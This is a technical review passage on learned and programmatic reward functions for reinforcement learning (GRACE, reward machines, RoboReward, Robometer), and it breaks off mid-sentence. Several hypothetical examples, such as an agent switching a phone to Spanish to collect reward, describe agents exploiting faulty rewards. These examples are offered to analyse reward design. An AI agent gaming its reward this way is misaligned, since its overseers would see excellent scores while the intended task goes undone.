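A reward program can score every recording correctly and still contain assumptions that no recording tests, such as which number stands for a door. These assumptions are harmless until the environment changes, but then even a small change can make the reward wrong. Sapora and colleagues warn that reward programs are brittle in this way and say that neural networks "often degrade more gracefully", but they measure neither. Their own programs support the warning. Their claim about networks is weaker, because neural reward models can also fail badly when something familiar changes.

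### Kinds of hard-coded assumption

Most of the assumptions in the programs described so far fall into five groups:

| Assumption | Example | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | A door has the code 4 | A new version of the environment numbers its objects differently |
| Labels and text patterns | The tab's label is "Timer" | The phone's owner switches it to Spanish |
| Coordinate conventions | The first index of the grid is the horizontal position | Another library stores the rows first |
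| Order of events | People type the digits of a time from left to right | The app replaces its keypad with scroll wheels |
| Default values | If no key lies on the grid, the agent is holding it | The key starts inside a box |

Changes to the environment harm some reward programs more than others. If the timer is set with scroll wheels, someone who sets the seconds first passes through 00:35 on the way to 16:35. The timer program gives no credit for the correct seconds, because it matches digits from the left, but the finished timer still earns 100. Putting the key inside a box does more harm to the six-line key-and-door program. The program then gives a reward of 0.1 from the first step, so the agent gets no extra reward for finding the key.

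Default values deserve the most attention, because they often determine what the program returns after one of the other assumptions has failed.

### Wrong codes in a BabyAI program

The BabyAI program with the wrong codes for doors and boxes has a table of eight object codes. Five of them differ from the Farama Foundation's own constants:

| Object | Code in the program | Code in MiniGrid | What the program's code means in MiniGrid |
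|---|---|---|---|
| Empty cell | 0 | 1 | Unseen cell |
| Wall | 1 | 2 | Empty cell |
| Floor | 2 | 3 | Wall |
| Door | 3 | 4 | Floor |
| Key | 5 | 5 | Key |
| Ball | 6 | 6 | Ball |
| Box | 8 | 7 | Goal square |
| Agent | 10 | 10 | Agent |

The first four codes would be right if MiniGrid's list began with "empty" instead of "unseen". Perhaps the language model guessed the table and the search corrected only the codes that affected a score. The program uses the codes for empty cells, walls and floors only when an instruction names them, so those errors are otherwise harmless.

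Adding demonstrations doesn't test the door code if they all come from a level where the target is never a door. In the GoToObj level, the target is always a ball, a box or a key, according to the Farama Foundation. Neither eight demonstrations nor 500 would test the door code there, and neither would held-out trajectories from the same level. Missing examples are a less likely explanation for the box code. If the three types are equally likely, the chance that eight demonstrations include no box as a target is (2/3)⁸, or about 4%. The program therefore probably came from a level with other targets, such as one of those with a red ball, but Sapora and colleagues don't say which.

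The effect of a wrong code depends on what the program returns when it finds no target on the grid, which is 100 in the earlier version and 0 in the later one. The printed comparison shows no change to the object codes, so both versions would look for a door under the wrong number:

| Change | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| The target is a door | 100 on every step | 0 on every step |
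| The instruction names no colour ("go to a ball") | 100 on every step | Works |
| The instruction names an unknown object ("go to the red chest") | Error | Error |
| The state contains only the agent's own view | 0 on every step | 0 on every step |

The last row follows from Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.wrappers*. The code that produces the full grid writes a 10 into the agent's cell, but the code that produces the agent's own view does not. Both versions first search for the 10 and return 0 if they don't find it.

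The same source settles the question of the compass labels, because it shows that the full grid stores the horizontal position first. What the program calls a row is really a column, so its comments are wrong even though its code is right. If someone fed it a grid with the rows first, an agent facing right would earn 100 when the target was below it, and only 0.5 for facing the target properly. The distances would not change, so the smaller rewards for getting closer would look normal. Since an attempt ends only on real success, the agent could stand in the wrong place and collect 100 on every remaining step.

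### One button and three failures

Suppose that the goal is to stop a stopwatch, and that the app's main button reads "Pause" while the stopwatch runs and "Start" while it is stopped. Here are three ways to write the reward:

```python
def check_start(button):
    return 1.0 if button == "Start" else 0.0

def check_pause(button):
    return 0.0 if button == "Pause" else 1.0

def check_table(button):
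    return {"Start": 1.0, "Pause": 0.0}[button]
```

No recording from an English phone can tell them apart. On a Spanish phone each fails in a different way:

| Button | check_start | check_pause | check_table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Iniciar (start) | 0 | 1 | Error |
| Pausar (pause) | 0 | 1 | Error |

A crash is the least harmful failure, because training stops and the error message shows which line failed. However, some training code catches errors and substitutes a number, which turns the crash into one of the other two failures. A reward that is always 0 wastes a training run. It is easy to spot in the logs, although someone might take it as a sign that the task is too hard for the agent.

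The false success is the worst of the three when the agent can seek it out. If the phone always stays in Spanish and attempts have a fixed length, the agent learns no more from a constant reward of 1 than from a constant 0. But if the agent starts on an English phone and can open the settings, it can switch the language to Spanish and earn 1 on every step while the stopwatch runs, and its average reward would look excellent.

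The timer program in Sapora and colleagues' paper can fail mildly or seriously when the environment changes. If the request stays in English and only the tab's label changes, the program no longer gives the 0.2 reward for opening the right tab. It still rewards correct digits, and it gives 100 for the finished timer as long as the display keeps its format. Requests in Spanish cause more serious errors. Given "16 minutos y 35 segundos", the program recognises neither "minutos" nor "segundos", so it falls back on the abbreviation "min", ignores the 35 seconds and gives 100 for a timer of 16:00. It reads "6 horas" as six minutes because its last fallback treats any number as minutes.

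### How much harm each kind of error does

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, compared false positives (rewards for behaviour that does not follow the instruction) with false negatives (missing rewards for behaviour that does). They tested agents in MiniGrid and two video games, using artificial rewards that made one kind of error or the other. False positives lowered the final score more than false negatives did. Their theory supports this result. A bonus that never overstates how close the agent is to the goal can mislead training only by a limited amount, but a single overestimate can break the condition that limit depends on.

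But Huang and colleagues' agents also received the true reward for reaching the goal, so when a bonus was missing, they lost only guidance. If a reward program is the only source of reward and it misses every success, the agent has nothing to learn from. Huang and colleagues' result therefore does not show that a constant reward of 0 is a mild failure.

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) examines language models that reward their own answers, and finds that excess rewards do much more damage than missing ones when the total amount of error is the same. *TinyV* (2025) proves, under some assumptions, that rejecting a language model's correct answers makes each training step less productive.

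The ranking has exceptions. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that some errors hardly matter, including errors on outputs that the initial policy is very unlikely to produce. Under-rewarding mediocre outputs can speed up training, because an agent may otherwise keep producing them instead of finding better ones. If something similar holds for phone agents, the language switch is a serious problem only for an agent that has some chance of trying it.

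### Whether neural rewards degrade more gracefully

The studies described earlier give mixed evidence. Fu and colleagues' neural reward still worked in the damaged ant, though less well. Kalra and Brown's neural reward failed as completely as their readable trees when the cart started at the edge of its track.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested neural rewards on a change that should not matter. A simulated robot arm has to handle the larger of two cubes, one red and one blue. Within each task, the larger cube always had the same colour during training, so a network could learn the colour instead of the size. The networks learned from comparisons between a trajectory with the larger cube and one with the smaller. Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colours and measured how often the reward still ranked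 the right trajectory higher, where guessing gives 0.5:

| Task | Numerical state, same colours | Numerical state, swapped | Images, same colours | Images, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 0.980 | 0.540 | 0.833 | 0.167 |
| Push | 1.000 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.610 |
| Place | 1.000 | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.460 |
| Pull | 1.000 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.053 |

With a numerical state, three of the four rewards remained fairly accurate, which fits the claim that the rewards degrade gracefully. The claim does not hold with images. On Pull, the reward function scored the wrong cube higher about 95% of the time, so an agent trained on it would learn to do the opposite of what its owner wanted. This is a false success, with no error message or constant output to reveal it.

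Hwang and colleagues built this trap deliberately, and colour and size are rarely linked so perfectly in real data. They also did not test a program. A program that checked for red would fit the Pull comparisons equally well and fail in the same way, though someone reading the code could see that it checked for red.

Accuracy also improved when each comparison came with a reason, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the network's internal representation of trajectories. Training then makes the preference depend on the part of the representation along this direction, and pushes the rest to score both trajectories equally. On Pull with images, training on all four tasks together, two with a larger red cube and two with a larger blue one, raised accuracy after the swap from 0.053 to 0.587, and adding reasons raised it to 0.980. On Pick with a numerical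 state and two training tasks, giving reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons worked nearly as well as giving them for all, with accuracies of 0.783 and 0.820.

Vision-language models used as rewards show a similar weakness when the words change instead of the colours. Huang and colleagues took recordings that matched their instructions and created mismatches by reversing the recording, negating the instruction, swapping the order of two sub-tasks or cutting one off. The models still gave high scores, even after fine-tuning on expert trajectories from the same games.

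### Programmatic policies and their inputs

There is more research on changed environments for *policies* written as programs, which choose actions instead of scoring states. Several earlier studies found that these policies handle new race tracks or larger mazes better than neural ones. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) re-examined these comparisons in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* and found that much of the advantage came from differences in the experiments.

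One difference between the programs and the neural networks was their input. In Karel, a grid world where a robot moves and collects markers, the programs could check only the cells around the robot. A network given the whole grid learned most of the small mazes but scored almost nothing on 100×100 grids. Rajabpour and colleagues trained a simpler network on the programs' restricted view plus the robot's last action. On the large grids, it did at least as well as the programs on all five tasks and scored a perfect 1.00 on four of them.

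In a car-racing simulator, the difference between neural drivers and programs came from speed. The neural drivers completed laps faster on their training track but crashed on new ones. When Rajabpour and colleagues halved the reward for speed, about 70% to 75% of the 13 networks that learned the easier training track could also finish the two new tracks. All four networks that learned the harder track finished their new tracks. However, 28 of the 45 training runs never produced a driver that could complete the training track.

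Programs kept an advantage on some problems. When leaving a parking space became harder, the networks' success rate fell from 86% to 18%, while the programs' fell only from 26% to 16%. In a maze with few walls, a language model wrote a standard search algorithm that worked on mazes of any size, while a network with memory scored about 0.1. The program search was run only once for this comparison, and the algorithm assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells.

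These numbers do not apply to rewards, but GRACE's comparison with GAIL on BabyAI has the same weakness. A fair test of brittleness would give code and neural rewards the same inputs before changing the environment.

### Finding and repairing broken assumptions

A perturbation test changes one thing at a time and checks whether the reward responds as it should. For example, the preferred trajectory should still rank first after the cubes' colours are swapped, but not after their sizes are swapped. When the reward is a program, a reader can derive the tests from the code by varying each constant, label and default in turn.

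The BabyAI program could be tested on an existing level, described in Farama Foundation's *Action Obj Door*. The level uses the same wording, "go to the" followed by a colour and an object, but includes doors. A single state in which the agent faces the right door would show that the program returns 0 instead of 100. The level also includes instructions to open doors and pick things up. Because the program ignores the verb, even with the door code corrected it would return 100 when the agent is only standing in front of a door it should open.

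GRACE repairs a reward program by resuming the search with a trained agent's trajectories as negative examples. This can correct false successes, but it can't correct a program that returns 0 for everything on a Spanish phone. Such a program already ranks all the new negative states below the old expert states, so it appears to make no mistakes. Correcting it takes at least one demonstration on a Spanish phone. Sapora and colleagues did not try resuming the search after this kind of change, so it is unclear how many new demonstrations a repair would need.

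### Reward machines that tolerate unreliable events

Zhou and Li's programs carried over from small mazes to larger ones partly because they refer to events instead of positions. But something such as a sensor or an object detector still has to recognise the events, and it will sometimes be wrong. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, developed a way to learn reward machines despite such mistakes.

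Even a good sensor can be unreliable for rare events. In one of their examples, an agent has to fetch coffee in an office of 108 cells, two of which have a coffee machine. The sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not a machine is there. When it reports one, the probability that it is correct is only

0.99 × 2 / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) = 0.65

because the other 106 cells produce many false alarms. Parac and colleagues' method, Prob-IRM, keeps these probabilities instead of deciding at once whether the event happened. As the agent moves, the method tracks how likely each stage of the task is. To learn the machine, it draws ten possible versions of each recorded attempt, with each event present or absent according to its probability. A logic-based learner then looks for a short machine that explains most of these versions, and pays a penalty for each one it leaves unexplained.

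The method compares the machine's predictions with the actual outcome of each attempt. It may learn a new machine if the average error since the last update exceeds a threshold, which corresponds to giving the true outcome a probability of roughly 55%. The same check could also detect a change in the environment.

Parac and colleagues tested Prob-IRM on office errands and on a game with moving coloured balls, using sensors that were correct 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. In most of the tests, only the sensor for the first required event was unreliable. Prob-IRM generally performed about as well as a handwritten machine. An earlier method that treats every report as correct solved most of the tasks with perfect sensors but did much worse with unreliable ones.

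A fixed cut-off is a simpler solution, but its success depends on the value chosen. With sensors that were right 80% of the time, accepting every event with a probability above 0.7 worked well, but a cut-off of 0.9 rejected every event, so the method could not learn a machine.

At the same 80%, agents reliably learned to visit up to three places in order, but began to struggle with four and did very badly with five. The sensors are more likely to make a mistake during a longer task, so fewer of the successful attempts are recorded correctly.

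Prob-IRM also needs more information than GRACE. Someone has to know how reliable each sensor is, and the agent has to know for certain whether each attempt succeeded. The method does not update its estimate of a sensor's reliability, even if a button changes language and a detector for the word "Pause" starts missing the event every time instead of occasionally. The growing error would probably prompt the method to learn a new machine, but that machine would depend on the same detector.

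## Concepts that are hard to write as code

Parac and colleagues' method can work with a sensor that is often wrong, but somebody still has to provide the sensor, which is the hard part for a concept such as "cat". A one-line program can reward a robot for getting closer to a cat if it is given both their positions, but nobody knows how to write a short program that finds the cat from a camera image alone.

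### Doors on a grid and cats in pixels

In MiniGrid's symbolic grid, three lines are enough to check whether the agent is next to a door:

```python
def next_to_door(state):
    agent = np.argwhere(state[:, :, 0] == 10)[0]   # 10 = agent
    doors = np.argwhere(state[:, :, 0] == 4)       # 4 = door
    return (np.abs(doors - agent).sum(axis=1) == 1).any()
```

The program is short because 10 always means the agent and 4 always means a door. Even a 64×64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers, and none of them means "cat" on its own. If the cat moves slightly to the left, many of the numbers change, but the image still shows a cat. A grey cat may also share more pixel values with a grey cushion than with a ginger cat. A rule about individual pixels would have to allow for every combination of fur, posture, distance and lighting.

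A trained image classifier is a program that can recognise cats, but almost all of its length is learned weights. Nobody can read these weights, and the counting argument gives no reason to expect eight examples to determine them.

The tests of GRACE avoid this problem because the environments supply the symbols:

| Test | What the reward program receives | What gives the input its meaning |
|---|---|---|
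| BabyAI | A grid with three integers per cell | MiniGrid's codes for objects, colours and status |
| Android | A text description of the screen | The labels on the app's buttons and tabs |
| MuJoCo | A list of positions, angles and speeds | A fixed order, so each place in the list always holds the same quantity |

Sapora and colleagues also showed the language model a picture of the BabyAI grid while it wrote the program, but the finished program used only the integers. They call MuJoCo a "non-symbolic" environment. Its values are continuous, but feature 5 is always the robot's forward speed, so a program can refer to it directly. A program can't use pixel 5 of a photograph this way, because what that pixel shows changes from one photograph to the next.

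A robot in a kitchen has no such list. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning with subtasks, describes a typical solution, in which an expert writes Python classes that represent the environment for the reward code. According to *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, this works best in simulators and in places fitted with sensors. Elsewhere, the variables that a reward needs are often noisy, incomplete or unavailable.

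### When the symbols are there but too numerous

Neural reward models beat GRACE on the humanoid, although the simulator supplied all the relevant quantities. Sapora and colleagues suspect there were too many for a language model to read as text. A Hopper state has 11 numbers, while a humanoid state has a few hundred, so even 100 humanoid states fill many pages.

The debug function's statistics shorten the text but describe one feature at a time. If the expert's legs alternate and a bad walker's legs swing together, each leg may have the same average position and spread in both cases, so the summary would show no difference. A neural network receives the whole list at once and can learn combinations of features. One way to test Sapora and colleagues' explanation would be to tell the language model what each number measures and see whether the humanoid results improve.

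Another solution is to shorten the simulation record before writing a reward. In *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026), the reward program reads a record annotated with named patterns instead of raw numbers. It can check whether, when and in what order patterns occurred, and combine these checks with AND, OR and NOT. One example goal is to pot the 9-ball in the lower left pocket without touching a cushion.

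The program also gives partial credit equal to the share of its main conditions that are true, which can produce odd rewards. If the pool program has two conditions, "the ball is in the pocket" and "the ball touched no cushion", a player who never takes the shot earns 0.5, and so does one who pots the ball off a cushion. This flaw is easy to see because the conditions have names. But the reward also depends on accurate annotations. If they miss a cushion contact, a ball potted off the cushion earns full credit.

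### Code that looks for colours and shapes

If no symbols are available, a language model can try to write the image processing as well. Venuto, Islam and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Code as Reward*, two years before GRACE. Asking a large vision-language model for a reward at every step is slow and can give unreliable answers, so they instead showed GPT-4 a picture of the start of a task and one of the end. GPT-4 inferred the goal, divided it into subtasks and wrote scripts that find the relevant objects and check whether each subtask is complete.

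The scripts for Door Key define objects by colour and number of corners. The agent is a red shape with three corners, the door is a yellow rectangle, and the key is a yellow shape with more than four corners. The key counts as picked up when it disappears from the image, and the door counts as open when its outline changes from roughly a square to a narrower rectangle.

Venuto and colleagues tested the scripts on two expert trajectories and 100 random ones. Every subtask had to be completed in both expert trajectories and in fewer than 10% of the random ones. If a script failed, GPT-4 tried again. An early script counted the key as collected whenever the agent came near it, which happened in 43% of the random trajectories, so the script failed the test. GPT-4 needed only a few attempts for most scripts, but it failed 11 times before writing one that could find an M-shaped block in a robot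 task.

Agents that received these rewards in addition to the benchmark's own learned the 8×8 Door Key task within a million steps, while agents with only the benchmark's reward did not. In three robot tasks, Venuto and colleagues used the rewards to score four existing policies, from random to expert, instead of training agents. The rewards clearly separated all four policies on one task but gave the expert and the next-best policy similar scores on the other two.

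All of this code is readable, including the part that handles vision. The errors arise where the visual description differs from the concept. Venuto and colleagues made every key and door yellow and kept the colours fixed in the robot tasks. They report that similar colours, shadows, overlapping objects and low resolution cause problems. A change of colour could also cause a false success. If the script looks only for a yellow key, it would count a blue key as having disappeared, and the agent would get the reward without moving.

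The test on recorded trajectories can miss errors too. Venuto and colleagues point out that a script might detect only one of several red blocks that belong in a bowl. The script would still pass the test, because the expert eventually puts that block in the bowl and a random agent rarely does. But it would reward an agent for moving that block and leaving the rest. They suggest also requiring that the script report success only near the end of an expert trajectory.

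Code can identify objects in MiniGrid by their colour and corners because MiniGrid draws every object as a simple shape in a flat colour, but no comparable description of a cat exists.

### Code that calls a pretrained network

Sapora and colleagues suggest giving the language model a library of pretrained networks, such as object detectors and segmentation models, which find the outlines of objects. The reward program could then be almost as short as the one for the grid:

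```python
def reward(image, depth):
    cats = detect(image, "cat")
    return float(any(distance(cat, depth) < 1.0 for cat in cats))
```

A reader of the code can see that the robot has to come within a metre of a cat, and can change that distance to two metres, but can't see what `detect` classifies as a cat.

*SYNAPSE* (2024) learns programs that represent a person's preferences. Each demonstration consists of images from a robot's trajectory and the person's explanation in ordinary language. The system starts with a library of pretrained neural modules and basic mathematical operations. After each demonstration, it updates the program, which must remain consistent with all earlier demonstrations. The explanation supplies information that the images lack, such as which visible objects mattered to the person.

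Liu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *VLS*, use pretrained vision in a different way. Their system takes a robot policy that has already been trained and corrects its movements while the robot works, so that it can handle new objects, positions and instructions. It does not learn the reward from demonstrations. A vision-language model writes it from the instruction and the current scene, as follows:

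1. The vision-language model lists the objects that matter for the instruction.
2. A segmentation model called SAM outlines each object in the image, and another network, DINOv2, computes a description of each small patch.
3. The system uses a depth camera to place the outlined pixels in three dimensions, then groups them into a few keypoints, such as one on a mug and one on a plate.
4. The vision-language model divides the task into stages and writes a reward function for each stage in terms of the keypoints.

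The reward for reaching the mug might be minus the squared distance between the gripper and the mug's keypoint. Unlike the key-and-door program, this function has a useful slope. If the mug is 30 centimetres to the right, the reward rises as the gripper moves right. Liu and colleagues allow only smooth operations of this kind, so that the system can use the slope. The robot's policy starts with random movements, and over several steps the system shifts them in the direction that raises the reward.

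The system moves on to the next stage when the reward rises above a high threshold, and strengthens the correction when the reward falls below a low one. When the reward is between the two, the system stays in the same stage. The gap keeps a small measurement error from switching the robot back and forth.

On CALVIN, a simulated table with cubes, a drawer, a door, a button and a switch, the corrected policy averaged 94% success with the cubes and 87% with the other objects. These rates are 7.4 and 9.6 times those of the uncorrected policy. On LIBERO-PRO, which changes the instructions or moves the objects, average success rose from 23.7% to 36.8%. With a real robot and a mug it had never seen, the score rose from 0 to 40%. (A correct grasp counted as half a success, so some of those mugs may never have reached the plate.)

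On CALVIN, VLS also outperformed two earlier ways of steering the same policy by 15 to 25 percentage points. One of them, DynaGuide, uses no code and scores movements by the distances between DINO features of images. This is the closest comparison with a neural reward, and it suggests that code can make better use of a vision network's output than a simple measure of visual similarity. But VLS also used a vision-language model to interpret the task, so the code may not account for all of the improvement. Without the correction based on the slope, VLS's success rate fell almost to zero. Liu and colleagues name the main limitation as the extra computation, which slows the robot's decisions.

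VLS keeps the stages and distances readable, but it shifts errors to the placement of the keypoints. If the system puts the mug's keypoint on the plate, the robot reaches for the plate even though the code is correct. Someone checking the reward therefore has to look at the keypoints drawn on the image as well as the code. Liu and colleagues do not report how many failures came from misplaced keypoints and how many from the reward functions.

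### How a small detector error becomes a large one

A program can greatly magnify the errors of the network it calls. Suppose that a cat detector has a false-positive rate of 5%, so it reports a cat in one of every 20 images that contain none. A program calls it at each of 100 steps and ends the task with a reward at the first detection. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false detection in an attempt without a cat is

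1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.994

The program therefore rewards more than 99% of the attempts in which the robot never finds a cat. The detector is right on 95% of individual images without a cat, so a fitness score averaged over single states would hardly reveal the problem. Venuto and colleagues' test would catch it, because it counts the whole random trajectories that the program marks as successful. The detector's error rate would have to be about 1 in 2,000 to keep false successes below 5% of attempts.

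A small change to the program helps much more than a slightly better detector. If the program requires three detections in a row, the probability of a false success falls to about 1.2%. The program can also give a reward of 1 for every step with a detection and let the attempt continue. A robot that never finds the cat then collects about 5 from false detections. If the detector recognises a real cat 90% of the time, a robot that reaches the cat at step 50 and stays there collects about 48. The detector still makes errors, but success and failure now receive clearly different rewards. Someone who knows the detector's error rate can tell from the code which of these cases applies.

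Real errors are seldom independent, however, because consecutive images look alike. The detector may mistake a cushion for a cat for as long as the cushion is in view, in which case requiring three detections in a row does not help. If one room in 20 has such a cushion and the detector makes no other mistakes, at most 5% of attempts end in a false success at first. But a robot that trains on this reward can learn to look for the cushion.

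Detector errors can also lead the search to a wrong program. Parac and colleagues note that wrong event reports lead to wrong reward machines. In GRACE, a false detection would look like a mistake in the code, so the language model might rewrite a correct condition. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) argues that such errors are unavoidable outside simulators. For example, a self-driving car must use obstructed cameras and laser scanners to judge whether a pedestrian is crossing.

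### A program with a trainable network inside

Pretrained detectors may not cover an unusual concept, such as a table laid the way a particular family likes it. For such cases, Sapora and colleagues propose writing the reward's logic and shaping as code that calls a small network, trained on the demonstrations, for the one part that is hard to program. They did not test this idea, and the closest experiments by others each change an important part of it.

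The first difficulty is how to train the network when nobody has labelled the images. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, start with a known reward machine whose symbols have no known appearance. The agent knows, for example, that it has to visit a pickaxe, a door and some lava, but not what any of them look like. A network looks at each image and gives a probability for each symbol. As in the method of Parac and colleagues, the machine then keeps a probability for each stage:

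qₜ = p₁ · qₜ₋₁M₁ + p₂ · qₜ₋₁M₂ + …

Here qₜ lists the probabilities of the stages after step t, p₁ is the probability that the image shows symbol 1, and the table M₁ describes how that symbol moves the machine between stages.

Suppose that picking up a key moves the machine from stage 1 to stage 2, where the reward is 0.1 instead of 0. If the network outputs a probability of 0.8 that the key was picked up, the machine is in stage 2 with probability 0.8 and predicts a reward of 0.1 with the same probability. If the actual reward is 0.1, the training error is −log 0.8 = 0.22. Raising the network's probability to 0.9 would reduce the error to 0.11. Every operation is smooth, so gradient descent can train the network to recognise a key without any labelled images.

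Umili and colleagues tested this in a small grid world, with either 64×64 images or the agent's coordinates as input. Their agents did much better than agents with a recurrent network, which has memory but no built-in information about the task. They did almost as well as agents given the correct symbols from the start, especially when the input was coordinates.

However, the environment gave rewards during training, for progress as well as success. Umili and colleagues found that the network learned little from a reward for success alone, which shows only that the last image contained one of the three required items, not which one. GRACE's BabyAI data, with one final state per demonstration, have the same weakness. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) uses the same kind of machine for agents that learn many tasks, and reports that this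 reduces the problem with rare rewards.

The network can also learn the wrong names for items. If the task is to visit the pickaxe, the door and the lava in any order, there are six ways to assign the three names to the three items, and all six predict the rewards perfectly. Umili and colleagues call the wrong assignments reasoning shortcuts. Their algorithm finds the shortcuts that no amount of data could rule out. Out of 3,125 possible assignments, it found an average of about 27 per task for tasks that only required visits, and 6 for tasks that also required the agent to avoid something. A shortcut does no harm in the original task, but if someone reuses the network in a program with the instruction "avoid lava", the agent may avoid doors instead.

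Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, learned both the reward machine and the network from rewards. Their agents generally did better than agents with recurrent networks. They describe the result as far more explainable than ordinary deep reinforcement learning, but the symbols have no names, so a reader would have to look at the images that trigger symbol 2 to find out that it means "door". The method also had to be given the correct number of symbols in advance, which they acknowledge is often unrealistic.

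The names are more reliable if people label examples of each symbol. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier for simple properties such as "red" and "triangle" on a fixed set of labelled trajectories. A person can then combine these properties in a reward machine, for example to reach a red triangle, then a green object, then a blue object that is not a triangle. The agent uses the classifier to compute its own rewards during training. In an image-based grid world and a simulated robot task, this worked better than learning to link whole task descriptions to behaviour, and it extended to tasks that were not in the labelled data. The reward machine is fully readable, but the classifier can still be wrong. Since the agent never sees the true reward during training, it will pursue objects that the classifier mislabels as red.

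These methods rely on the smooth form of a reward machine or on labels, and ordinary Python code has neither. *Data-Efficient Learning with Neural Programs* (2024) describes a way to train a network that feeds its output into any program, even one that calls GPT-4. The method samples possible symbols from the network's probabilities, runs the program on them, and uses the results to estimate how the network should change. The method did better than purely neural networks on tasks with GPT-4 calls.

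Combining this with GRACE would raise two further problems. GRACE tries about 2,000 programs per task, and each new program might need its own trained network before the search could score it. When a program gave a state the wrong reward, the language model would have to work out whether the error came from the code or the network.

The other problem is the small amount of data. The language model's knowledge helps it write code from eight demonstrations, but it does not help a new network learn to recognise what is in an image. If the cat was lying on the same rug in all eight recordings, the network could learn to recognise the rug instead, and the code would still call it as `near_cat(image)`.

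## Large datasets and pretrained reward models

Training on a thousand recordings of cats in different places would stop a network from mistaking a rug for a cat, but it is less clear how much the recordings would improve the code that uses the network. Sapora and colleagues say it is unclear how well GRACE could use a massive dataset, and their experiment on the amount of data used at most eight demonstrations per BabyAI level. Neural reward models improve with more data, but the kind of data and pretraining account for at least as much of the gains measured so far as the number of recordings. Pretraining also lets neural models learn from a handful of demonstrations, which weakens the argument that programs are better because they need few demonstrations, the main argument for them besides readability.

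### Why extra demonstrations may help a program less

With its structure fixed, the six-line key-and-door program has only 363 possible settings. Once the demonstrations have ruled out all but one, further demonstrations don't change the program. They may include more cases where its reward drops when the agent stands in the doorway, but no choice of the three codes corrects that. A network has thousands of weights left to adjust, so it could still learn to handle the doorway.

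Python sets no such limit, because a program can be any length. With its alphabet of 64 tokens, the description-length bound would guarantee an error of at most 1% for a program of about 2,400 tokens that fits a million independent examples. A large dataset would therefore justify a much more detailed reward, but getting a search to write one is difficult.

When the dataset is large, each prompt to GRACE's language model contains only a small sample of the demonstrations or of the current program's mistakes. If 95% of the mistakes involve doors and 5% involve boxes, a prompt showing ten mistakes has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of including at least one that involves a box. Leaving out the box mistakes at first does little harm, because once the model has corrected the door code, all the remaining mistakes involve boxes.

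The procedure suits a program with a few large faults. If a million recordings revealed hundreds of small, unrelated faults, each rewrite could fix only a few of them and might introduce others. Gradient descent handles this case better because every example in a batch contributes to a small change in all the weights.

The debug function summarizes the whole dataset, but a table of averages and percentiles is the same length for ten demonstrations as for a million. More data makes the table's numbers more precise but adds no new kinds of information unless the language model also writes a more detailed summary.

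### Selecting a program and writing a richer one

Large datasets are easy to use for choosing among existing programs because the computer only has to run them. If a program takes 50 microseconds per state, scoring it on 100,000 states takes five seconds, and scoring 2,000 programs takes less than three hours on one processor. If those states were independent and the search had not used them, all 2,000 measured error rates would be within 0.75 percentage points of the true ones with 95% confidence, compared with 84 points for eight states.

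Choosing among candidate programs with a large dataset would help with rare cases. A dataset covering many BabyAI levels would quickly distinguish a program with the right code for boxes from one with the wrong code. But selection can only return a program that the language model has already written, so if all 2,000 candidates ignore how gently a robot puts down a mug, the selected program will too.

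No published curve shows where GRACE stops improving as demonstrations are added. On BabyAI, eight demonstrations were enough for perfect accuracy, so adding more could not have improved it. The simulated humanoid, where GRACE did worse than the neural models, would be a more informative test. It is therefore reasonable to expect programs to gain less than networks from large datasets, but this has not been measured.

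### RoboReward

GAIL and AIRL learn a separate reward for each task. Newer neural reward models learn from many tasks and can score a new task from an instruction. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose vision-language model, with four and eight billion weights on 45,072 examples. Each example consists of a robot video, an instruction and a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (complete success).

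Most of the videos come from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot demonstrations. Since demonstrations show successes, a model trained on them alone could learn to answer 5 every time. Lee and colleagues therefore turned successes into failures. They changed a video's instruction, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut videos off before the robot had finished. A second source, RoboArena, supplied real attempts of mixed quality, scored by people.

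The test used 2,831 examples that people had checked, with task descriptions that did not appear in training. The table gives the average error in points on the five-point scale:

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion weights, before fine-tuning | 1.032 |
| Same model after fine-tuning | 0.845 |
| Same model, fine-tuned without shortened videos | 1.075 |
| Same model, fine-tuned without any artificial failures | 1.450 |
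| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion weights, before fine-tuning | 0.892 |
| Same model after fine-tuning | 0.665 |
| GPT-5 mini, without fine-tuning | 0.691 |

Fine-tuning without the artificial failures made the smaller model worse, and more demonstrations of success would probably not have fixed this. Error also varied widely between robots. On recordings of one two-armed robot, the larger model's error was 1.394, more than twice its average.

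Lee and colleagues then used the larger model's scores to train a real robot arm on two tasks in settings it had not seen. Success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80%, and success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 50%. When a person gave the rewards, the robot reached 90% and 75%. (Each figure comes from 20 trials.)

### Robometer

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger dataset of just over a million trajectories from people and 21 kinds of robot. Demonstrations are easy to label with progress because the label can rise evenly to 1 at the end. Failed attempts are harder to label because a robot may make progress and then undo it, for example by dropping a marker just before it reaches the pen holder.

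Robometer gets around this by also learning from comparisons. During training, the model sees two videos and an instruction, and predicts which video follows the instruction better. The pairs come from three sources:

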